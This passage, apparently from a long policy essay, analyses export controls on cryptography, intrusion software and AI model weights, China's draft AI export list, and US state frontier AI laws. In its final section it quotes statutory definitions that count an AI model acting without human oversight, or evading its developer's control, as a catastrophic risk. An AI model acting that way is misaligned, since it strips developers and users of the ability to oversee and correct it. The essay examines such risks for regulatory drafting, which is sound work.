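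These pressures all peaked at about the same time, so their timing cannot fully separate their effects. On this evidence, commercial pressure did the most to free products from export controls, and litigation shaped the rule for code. This is discouraging for researchers without industry support. Bernstein's case lasted eight years and never reached a final appellate ruling.

### The dispute of late 2026

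In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

By December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October. The agency was also reportedly considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. *The NSA's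 secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the accounts on December 8.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the government, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement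 did not mention a pause.

The statement cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an essay published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings. But she argues that caution about disclosure should not extend to slowing discovery, because adversaries can make the same discoveries and people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks.

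Her distinction addresses the fear of publishing too soon, but it does not fully address the fear of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work, and a thief can take an unpublished result from a laboratory's computers. A pause removes that danger for discoveries nobody has made yet. However, one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up nearly two-thirds of the lead.

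As in the 1970s, the NSA appears to have relied on requests whose legal basis outsiders cannot identify, and researchers changed their work before anyone published a rule. The category "cryptography research" is again broad. It includes attacking a cipher to repair it, so limiting the whole field would also hinder defenders. Foreign researchers are again at risk. One of Reuters' sources said that some could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

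However, the agency's aim has changed since the 1970s, when it worried that strong encryption would spread. In December 2026 it was urging organisations to adopt stronger encryption quickly because it was concerned about the discovery of attacks on the old kind. The 1981 arrangement applied to finished manuscripts and let authors refuse, whereas the reported proposals would apply to the research itself and the tools that customers use.

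The government also needs to persuade fewer people now. Hellman could defy a warning by reading a paper aloud, but an academic who depends on a commercial AI model loses that tool if a handful of companies agree to withhold it. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the NSA's directive would cut off academic access in this way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones cannot.

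## Intrusion software: how a rule against spyware caught security research

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that had set the 64-bit limit for encryption products, extended its control list to hacking tools. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but their wording also described much of the everyday work of finding and fixing security flaws. The United States took more than eight years to put a version of the controls into force.

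### A voluntary list and a human-rights problem

The Arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly every EU country. All members must agree to add or change an entry, but the Arrangement is not a treaty and cannot enforce its list. Each government writes the entries into its own law and decides which exports to license. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) makes the entries directly binding law in every EU member state.

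The Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 drew attention to repressive governments' use of Western spyware to watch dissidents (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Human-rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya. A British product, FinFisher, exploited weaknesses in software-update procedures to install itself unseen, and its maker marketed it to secret police, according to the law website Just Security. In 2012 British officials told the maker that it needed an export licence, but only because FinFisher contained controlled encryption, and spyware without such encryption would have needed no licence.

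Britain and France negotiated two new entries to close this gap. One covers systems that monitor traffic across a national network. The other, on intrusion software, caused the dispute.

### The definition and its two layers

A program counts as intrusion software if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone specially designed or modified it to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to one part of a device.
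2. The device is a computer or can connect to a network, as phones and smart meters can.
3. The program extracts or changes data, or diverts another program from its normal course so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine), copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

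An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program misbehave, and many exploits do this by diverting the program from its normal course. Researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The members therefore left intrusion software itself uncontrolled and instead controlled the equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. A researcher could email a captured virus to a colleague abroad without a licence, but a company selling police a console for infecting phones would need one. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they were aiming at large commercial surveillance systems, not at the exploits that researchers exchange.

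A further entry undercut this plan by controlling "technology", meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software itself. Researchers could export an exploit without a licence but might need one to explain how to build it.

### Five ordinary items under the 2013 text

An automatic updater changes data on the user's machine, so it meets the third condition. Most updaters still fall outside the definition because they use the operating system's own channels and don't evade anything. Updaters that bypass security features to install software without the user's involvement are a doubtful case, according to Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*.

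A debugger lets a programmer halt a running program, inspect its memory and change what it does next. It might have met the definition, but the exclusion explicitly names debuggers. The exclusion does not clearly cover related tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails. A debugger add-on built to turn such failures into working exploits would need a licence, because it generates intrusion software.

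Antivirus software reads files and alters the operating system, but it is normally designed to detect intruders, not to evade detection. However, most antivirus engines include a sandbox that runs captured malware and exchanges messages with it to learn what it does. In a comment to the US Commerce Department, the Dartmouth College researcher Sergey Bratus argued that such a sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software (Bratus 2015). A boxed product would still be exempt, because Wassenaar has a general exemption for software that the public can buy and install without help, but a system that the supplier installs for a large company might not be.

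A penetration-testing suite is a set of tools for breaking into a network at its owner's request. It generates exploits, delivers them and controls the machines they compromise, so the 2013 text plainly covered it. Police spyware does the same things, and the definition did not depend on whether the network's owner had agreed. The controls exempt published software, so they do not cover free suites.

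The fifth item is a private report. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes to the company. On the Commerce Department's 2015 reading, the researcher could send a description of the flaw and a sample exploit without a licence. But vendors give priority to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably despite modern protections, so a useful report explains how to do that, and the explanation would be controlled technology. If the researcher instead posted the explanation online, where criminals could also read it, the exemption for published information would apply. Unlike the encryption rules, which had restricted publication, these rules restricted the private warning that gives a company time to repair its product.

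### The American proposal of 2015

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its plan, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on May 20, 2015. The plan named penetration-testing products as covered and interpreted controlled technology to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would look favourably on applications to sell to most US subsidiaries, to established commercial partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would judge other applications case by case, partly on human-rights grounds.

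The plan set a presumption of refusal only for items that had or supported "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. Spyware companies value both, but so do researchers, because a newly discovered flaw is by definition a zero-day. The plan also withdrew the exemption for off-the-shelf software and let officials demand an applicant's source code.

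As with the cryptography rules of 1977, sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States counted as an export. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and some of his work, including research on electricity-grid devices, depended on confidentiality agreements with vendors. Together, these two facts could have meant that a conversation in his laboratory required a license, even though neither had anything to do with selling spyware to dictators.

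The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters had three main complaints: the entries covered more than their drafters intended, licensing would burden transactions that improve security, and the control on technology could cripple research. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, were among the critics. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) reports that Google called the rules dangerously broad and vague.

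The department had said in a published list of answers that it knew of no defensive products the rule would cover apart from penetration-testing tools. Bratus gave several examples, including deliberately vulnerable programs for training students. Cisco, a network-equipment company, had just released a tool that used a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover victims' files. The tool met the definition of intrusion software because it defeated the ransomware's protections and extracted data. Anything specially designed to deliver it would therefore have needed a licence.

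The same answers showed that the definition was also too narrow, because it excluded malware designed only to damage or destroy systems. The proposal would therefore have restricted the know-how for testing a power station's computers but not the know-how for wrecking them.

The companion entry on network surveillance drew far fewer comments. It covers only systems that have all of several listed capabilities, including searching a national network's traffic for particular people and mapping their contacts, and it excludes products designed for marketing or for managing network quality. By contrast, a program needed only one of several listed effects to qualify as intrusion software.

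### Techniques and purposes

A year before the comments, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) had set out the general objection in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*. They argued that the definition described common programming techniques and treated them as signs of hostile intent. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts and redirects running programs so that engineers can monitor or repair them. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran.

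These examples fit the clause on diverting a program better than they fit the whole definition, which also requires that a program be designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections. Detours less clearly meets that requirement. The argument about automation is stronger. Researchers were already building tools that automatically find flaws and write exploits for them, so that vendors can fix the most dangerous flaws first. Because these tools generate intrusion software, the two-layer design controlled them but not the exploits they produced.

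Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the device's user or administrator. This definition matches the harm more closely, since spying requires someone to receive the data, and it excludes authorised testing. But it would not cover, for example, a tool that planted incriminating files on a dissident's laptop and sent nothing back. The 2013 text did cover changes to a user's data.

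Supporters of the 2013 entries had good reasons to define spyware by what it does. A company could evade a definition based on purpose by relabelling its product, and the Italian spyware company Hacking Team already called its main product "Remote Control System". A licence requirement also allows sales, unlike a ban, as long as the company tells officials who the customer is and the officials do not refuse. Even before most governments had adopted the entries, they led the French exploit dealer VUPEN to announce that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries.

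Much of the trouble also came from the American plan rather than the international text. Wassenaar's exemption for off-the-shelf software would have protected many of the products that critics named, but the department withdrew it. The 2013 text was over-inclusive from the start, but the US proposal added scope creep, because the aim of keeping spyware from repressive governments does not justify requiring a license for a sale to a bank in Frankfurt. Human-rights groups had pressed for the entries, yet Hinck reports that they joined industry in opposing the American version.

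The supporters' case is weakest on technology, because their assurance that researchers could still exchange samples did not help those who needed to exchange explanations. Uncertainty about export rules also had effects outside the United States. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's rules applied.

### How the members repaired the text

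The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal and, after a critical hearing in Congress, decided that redrafting the American rule would not be enough. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said that the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls altogether. That December, its negotiators failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow them. Any change required consensus, which had made the controls hard to adopt and now made them hard to correct. EU countries had been applying the 2013 wording since 2015.

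The members agreed on a narrower text in December 2017, with the security researcher Katie Moussouris advising the American delegation. They made three main changes:

1. The controls on equipment and software now cover "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of operating it or communicating with it.
2. The technology controls no longer cover vulnerability disclosure, which means working on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or cyber incident response, which means sharing information about an attack with those responsible for the repair.
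3. The software control no longer covers basic updaters, if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update and the result is neither intrusion software nor a controlled tool.

The definition of intrusion software itself did not change.

The United States adopted the revised text in an interim rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called it "appropriately tailored", according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance* (2021). The rule added a licence exception that lets exporters make most sales of the controlled tools without applying for a licence.

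The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out the current conditions, which have applied since May 2022. The exception never applies to the most restricted destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. It generally excludes government customers in a wider group of countries that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It also excludes most private customers in China and Russia, but not banks, insurers, hospitals or US subsidiaries. An American company can therefore use the exception to sell a penetration-testing suite to a bank in Shanghai but not to the Saudi interior ministry.

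Finally, whatever the destination, an exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool against a system without the owner's permission. This condition distinguishes testing from spying, which the 2013 definition did not do.

| Item | 2013 wording | Current US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updater | Usually outside; doubtful if it bypasses protections | Exempt if the owner authorises the update and the result is not a controlled tool or intrusion software |
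| Debugger | Excluded by name | Excluded by name |
| Antivirus software | Sandbox arguably covered, unless sold off the shelf | Probably outside, since "communication with" is gone |
| Penetration-testing suite | Covered unless published | Covered unless published, but most sales need no licence |
| Private report of a flaw | Instructions for a reliable exploit covered | Exempt if the aim is to get the flaw fixed |

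The interim rule drew only 12 comments. Some argued that the exemptions were too narrow because researchers also share attack methods to prevent future incidents, when there is no particular flaw to fix. The department replied that many of these activities were never controlled and that published guidance would make this clear (Federal Register, 2022). One company warned that exporters would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before talking to them. The department agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement.

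The final rule also closed a loophole by adding the condition about the owner's permission to the separate licence exception for encryption products. Otherwise, a spyware company could have added encryption to its product and used that exception instead.

The department expected 170 more licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. That covers about half an hour of form-filling per application, but not the legal work of deciding whether a licence is needed. Even so, the burden is far smaller than the one the 2015 plan would have imposed. For the newly listed items, officials expected about 1,010 shipments a year to qualify for the exception and only 50 to need a licence.

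### Did the control reach spyware?

A licensing rule works only if officials are willing to refuse licences, and officials in Italy, Greece and Israel approved spyware exports they could have stopped. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence to sell its spyware abroad, and revoked it in 2016 after leaked emails had exposed customers including Sudan and Ethiopia. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed the export of Predator, a phone spyware product, to Madagascar. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies the Wassenaar lists through domestic law. Its defence ministry licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which governments used against journalists and activists.

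A German case provides better evidence for the control. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher's German companies with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. They could not have brought that charge without a licence requirement, but they brought it years after the alleged sale, when the business was already insolvent.

In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its interim rule, the US Commerce Department began restricting spyware companies by name. It put NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to listed companies without a licence. In 2023 it added Intellexa and Cytrox, the companies behind the Predator spyware. The department based these decisions on how customers had used the products, so it did not need a technical definition that separated spyware from security tools.

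Blacklisting can change a company's behaviour. The department listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, in February 2024 over its sales to Egypt, and removed it that October after the company agreed to leave dozens of countries. But blacklisting works only after someone has discovered the abuse, whereas an entry on a control list also applies to companies nobody has heard of yet. Its effect depends on how much the company needs American suppliers, and owners can evade it by moving the business to a new firm. Blacklisting also gives officials wide discretion over whom to name.

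### The European Union's human-rights test

The EU kept the Wassenaar entries and added a test of human-rights risk. Its 2021 export regulation (2021/821) defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. If such an item is not on the control list, an exporter still needs a licence when national authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal such an intended use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

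Suppose a French company designs a program for secretly tracking people through their phones, and no list entry describes it. Under this test, the company would probably need no licence to sell it to a Canadian police force for court-supervised investigations, but could need one to sell it to a ministry known for jailing journalists. A penetration-testing suite would normally fall outside the test because it is not designed for covert surveillance of people, though it would remain subject to the Wassenaar entry.

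This approach can cover new kinds of spyware without widening the technical definition, and it leaves most research unaffected. Its weakness is enforcement, because the exporter has a financial reason not to look closely at its customer, and the authorities that receive its warning belong to the same governments that approved earlier sales.

An AI model that can write working exploits would probably fall outside both the Wassenaar entry and the EU test, because a general-purpose model is not "specially designed" for intrusion or surveillance. A definition covering any model able to find and exploit flaws would close that gap, but it would also cover the models that defenders use to find the same flaws before attackers do. A capability test cannot separate the two uses, because the same model can be used with or without the permission of the system's owner.

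## Drafting devices that narrow a control list

Export officials have standard drafting devices to stop a control-list entry from covering too much. For example, clauses in the intrusion-software controls exempt reports of software flaws and authorised updates. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes many of the US versions in *Part 772*, the glossary of its export regulations. Officials wrote these devices for valves, rockets and machine tools, and some work poorly for AI models.

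### Closed lists and measurable parameters

Officials can extend an open list by analogy because it gives only examples, as President Biden's order did with "such as by". A closed list states every condition an item must meet. US entry 2A226 controls a valve only if it has a nominal size of at least 5 mm and a bellows seal, and is made entirely of, or lined with, aluminium, nickel or certain alloys. A 4 mm valve stays outside the entry until the government amends the text, even if an official worries about the buyer.

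The valve must meet all three conditions. By contrast, a chip counts as an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it meets any one of several conditions, such as being a flash-memory chip with 128 or more layers. When a drafter joins conditions with "any", each has to be narrow enough to justify control by itself.

Numerical limits give exporters certainty but can become outdated, as the limits on encryption key length did, and companies can build products that fall just below them. Drafters can set different limits for different hazards. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes, Biden's executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations for general models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

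### "Specially designed": catch, then release

A missile contains screws, wire and springs that are also used in washing machines. A control list entry that covered every part of a missile would cover much of the hardware trade. US rules avoid this by limiting many entries to "specially designed" items and defining that phrase in two steps.

The first step catches an item if, as a result of its development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry controls, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed product.

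The second step releases some of the parts, accessories and software that the first step caught. It releases all screws and other fasteners, washers, springs, wire and solder, including a bolt made for a missile. It also releases a part that does the same job as one already in production for an uncontrolled product, if the two have equivalent form and fit. It releases parts and software whose developers had no particular product in mind, or knew that both controlled and uncontrolled products would use them.

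BIS illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage-door opener. Entry 1A007 controls equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a coded signal, which someone could use to trigger a bomb, but its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonators usually need, so it is not specially designed for that purpose. A transmitter with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would count as specially designed.

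The release step does not apply to complete products, for which the "peculiarly responsible" test is the whole definition, according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs*. It also does not apply when "specially designed" appears in a note that exempts items from control. BIS explains elsewhere that the phrase already frees items in such a note, so applying the release step would put some of them back under control.

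BIS's *“Specially Designed” Definition* (2012) set out a draft of the definition, which was meant to give the Commerce and State Departments a common test. However, ION, a maker of seismic survey equipment, told the agency that the proposal would make controls stricter for items already on the list.

### "Required" technology

Entries on technology can spread even further than entries on parts. The 1977 rules on "technical data", for example, came to cover conference papers. The current rules usually control only technology "required" for the listed item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance.

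BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together can make a product that runs at 399 MHz. Adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", so a company can export A, B and C freely, although nobody could make the controlled product without them. D and E stay controlled even if a harmless product also uses them.

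This device resembles the uplift test for AI models, since both count only what an item adds to an uncontrolled baseline. It would work well for a method that turns an ordinary language model into a specialist in pathogen design, because it would control the method but not the ordinary training process. It would work badly if a model became dangerous because its developer had trained it for longer on more data. No separate method would then correspond to D and E, so the rule would have to cover general training methods or nothing.

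### Notes on measurement and exclusions

A parameter is clear only if the method for measuring it is clear. For rockets and drones, a technical note defines "range" as the maximum distance the design allows with full fuel tanks, ignoring operational restrictions. For drones, this is the one-way distance at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. Without the note, a company could sell a long-range drone as short-range by adding a software limit that the buyer could remove. For underwater vehicles, "range" means half the maximum distance, so a submersible that can travel 600 km has a range of 300 km.

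Biden's order took the same approach to AI, covering a model with dangerous abilities even if the developer supplied it with safeguards against their use. A threshold for AI would need more detail, because a model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use.

Exclusion notes name products that a control does not cover but that would otherwise raise doubts. Under the US rules, a "robot" must be multifunctional, move objects in three dimensions, have at least three servo-controlled devices and be programmable by its user. A note excludes five types of machine, including warehouse stacker cranes and arms that work only under manual or remote control. Such notes give certainty to the makers of the named machines, but they protect only products that the drafters thought of. The intrusion-software definition excluded debuggers by name but not fuzzers, so makers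 of fuzzers were unsure whether it covered their products.

The broadest exclusions cover published information and fundamental research. US export rules generally do not apply to technology or software that is publicly available without limits on further distribution. They also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily share such results widely and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. The second exclusion protects unpublished drafts, which the 1977 rules did not, but a researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement with a manufacturer can lose that protection.

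A separate exclusion covers "basic scientific research", defined as work that seeks to learn fundamental principles and is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". That wording would be a poor choice for an AI law because testing whether a model can help build a weapon has a practical aim, so the exclusion would not cover the researchers who do it.

### Design, capability and intent

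A definition can depend on what the developer made an item for, what the item can do, or what its user plans to do with it.

A design test, such as "specially designed", restricts ordinary commerce the least. But it would miss almost every frontier model, as the intrusion-software entry probably does, and the release for general-purpose software closely fits such models. The test would still cover a model that a company had trained specifically to write malware.

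A capability test, such as the one for a drone's range, disregards the developer's purpose. It can cover a general-purpose model that is good at designing pathogens, but it will also cover models that vaccine researchers depend on. *Legal Considerations* distinguishes capability definitions that give specific, objective criteria from those that use general terms and leave the evaluation to later interpreters. It suggests that specific criteria may work better in agency regulations than in statutes, because regulations are easier to update.

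An intent test, like the owner's-permission condition in the US licence exception for hacking tools, depends on what the user plans to do. The seller must be able to identify its customers, and criminals lie about their plans. The test also fails once a developer has published a model's parameters, because downloaders do not have to state their purpose.

For a general-purpose model, capability is the best test of whether special rules should apply. Intent can then help decide who gets access. A company that offers a model online could give verified defenders the model's full cyber abilities and restrict them for everyone else. For a downloadable model, only the capability test can be used, so errors in it matter more.

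### Counting false alarms and misses

Suppose regulators are considering 1,000 software tools, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 harmless. A broad definition that covers any tool able to find security flaws would catch 19 of the dangerous tools and 180 harmless ones. A narrow definition that covers only tools specially designed to break into systems undetected would catch 12 dangerous tools and 10 harmless ones, all of which the broad definition would also catch.

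The regulators could also keep the broad definition and add exclusions for debuggers, updaters and published research tools. Suppose these exclusions remove controls from 120 of the harmless tools but also from one additional dangerous tool. The table gives the weighted total of each definition's errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 5, 50 or 200.

| Definition | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 200 |
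|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 | 180 | 185 | 230 | 380 |
| Narrow | 8 | 10 | 50 | 410 | 1,610 |
| Broad with exclusions | 2 | 60 | 70 | 160 | 460 |

The narrow definition is best if a miss is less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the plain broad definition is best if a miss is more than 120 times as bad. Between those values, the broad definition with exclusions is best. People who disagree about how bad a miss is can therefore agree on the wording if their estimates all fall within that range.

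The example also shows how to judge a proposal to widen a definition. Of the 199 tools that the broad definition catches, 19 (about 10%) are dangerous, but the narrow definition already catches 12 of those 19. Widening the definition adds 177 tools, of which only 7 (4%) are dangerous, so 4% is the figure to compare with *C* / (*B* + *C*).

### The US entry on model weights

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added AI model weights to the US control list under a new entry, 4E091. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The "E" in the entry's number means that the list classes weights as technology, like manufacturing know-how, rather than as software.

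The entry used two of the devices described above, a measurable parameter and an exclusion for published information. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, it applied only to "closed" models and did not control weights freely available to the public.

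No official had to judge whether a model was dangerous, so the entry would have treated a closed model that was good only at translation the same as one that could design a pathogen, if both had taken enough computation to train. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also told cloud companies to treat helping to train a covered model as a warning sign if the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in certain countries.

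The exclusion for published weights had an odd result, already seen with private reports of software flaws. A company might have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to one laboratory abroad, but not to send weights it had already posted publicly. The exclusion is hard to defend as a way of containing dangerous capabilities. It makes more sense as protection for open research, and because a licence cannot recall weights that are already public.

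Nobody learned how the entry would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. According to BIS, that deadline was 120 days after publication.

### China's draft list of October 2026

China has since proposed a more detailed list. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until November 15. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

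The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but only restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. This is a finer distinction than the 2013 intrusion-software entries made.

The entry for large models is broader. According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), it would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The ranking condition cannot become outdated as computation gets cheaper, since there will always be a top ten. But it measures how a model compares with its rivals, which is little indication of danger, and a model could move in or out of the category because a competitor released something new.

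The entry for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, also relies on numbers. It would cover technology that lets an agent use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right tool at least 90% of the time, and succeed at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more. A good AI office assistant could meet these conditions. Exact numbers prevent disputes about whether a product qualifies, but they don't tie the category more closely to harm.

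Whether the draft is too broad depends on its purpose. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson on preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. 荣's article places more weight on keeping valuable technology in China, and traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government blocked the deal in April 2026. The registration rules reflect that concern, because they apply when a technology's owner or controller becomes foreign.

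The treatment of online access also fits the commercial purpose better. The spokesperson said that companies could offer restricted models abroad through apps, websites and programming interfaces without falling under the controls on large-model technology. Installing such a model on computers abroad would count as an export, though licensing would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. A foreign customer could therefore use a restricted model but not possess it. That protects Chinese companies' technology, but it does little to stop a foreign criminal from getting the model's help.

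The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which falls below the size limit at 1.6 trillion parameters but would still qualify through its place in the top ten. It would be exempt because its developer has already published the weights. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, would not be exempt.

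A company that wants to release a restricted model's weights for the first time still needs a licence. The spokesperson said that open-source releases would receive licences automatically, with approval almost as soon as the company files. This makes publication easy for now, but officials could slow approvals without changing the definition. The interim registration rules also leave room for discretion. They list three specific situations in which companies must register, then add any other that the ministry specifies by notice.

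## Defining the harm: casualties, causation and public information

American frontier AI laws define the harm a model might help cause, while China's draft list identifies powerful models mainly by size and ranking. California set the pattern with SB 53, whose definitions the legal website CounselStack reproduces. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, adapts the same wording.

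### The elements of the definition

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The minimums are the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

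1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from already publicly accessible information, lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software when the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

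The definition includes "storage" because a model can cause harm without being released. If thieves copy a model from a poorly secured server and use it to make a nerve agent that kills people, the way the developer stored the model may have contributed to the deaths.

"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that a developer could not reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes remote ones, but the text doesn't say how unlikely a danger must be to count as remote. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 5,000 people. The expected toll is half a death a year. One company could call that risk immaterial because the attack is very unlikely, while another could call it material because so many people would die. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would weigh a model's expected benefits against the probability and size of its catastrophic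 risks, but only for the largest developers, and a risk would still have to be "material" to be counted.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would pass the minimum. None of the definitions explains "serious injury". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both use "serious physical injury" in their rules on urgent incident reports but "serious injury" in their definitions. A court could infer that severe psychological harm counts towards the 50.

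In the state laws, the "single incident" phrase directly follows the words about property, so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to deaths. On that reading, the three listed causes would not apply to deaths either, and any foreseeable contribution to 51 deaths would qualify. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant that, since the list would lose most of its purpose. The FRONTIER Act puts a comma before the phrase, which makes it clearer that the limit applies to both kinds of harm.

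### Where the texts differ

The FRONTIER Act's exclusions for lawful federal activity and lost share value follow state precedents. All three state laws exclude lawful federal activity. If the military lawfully used a model in an air strike that killed 60 people, the risk would not count. The exclusion does not mention state police, foreign governments or unlawful federal acts. New York excludes lost equity value in a separate section. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's legislators added a similar exemption while amending SB 53.

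The larger differences concern weapons. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware and personally directs an attack that disables hospital computers, killing 60 patients. The state laws probably do not cover that risk, because a human supervised the attack and their weapons clause does not mention software. The FRONTIER Act could cover it as help with a cyber weapon.

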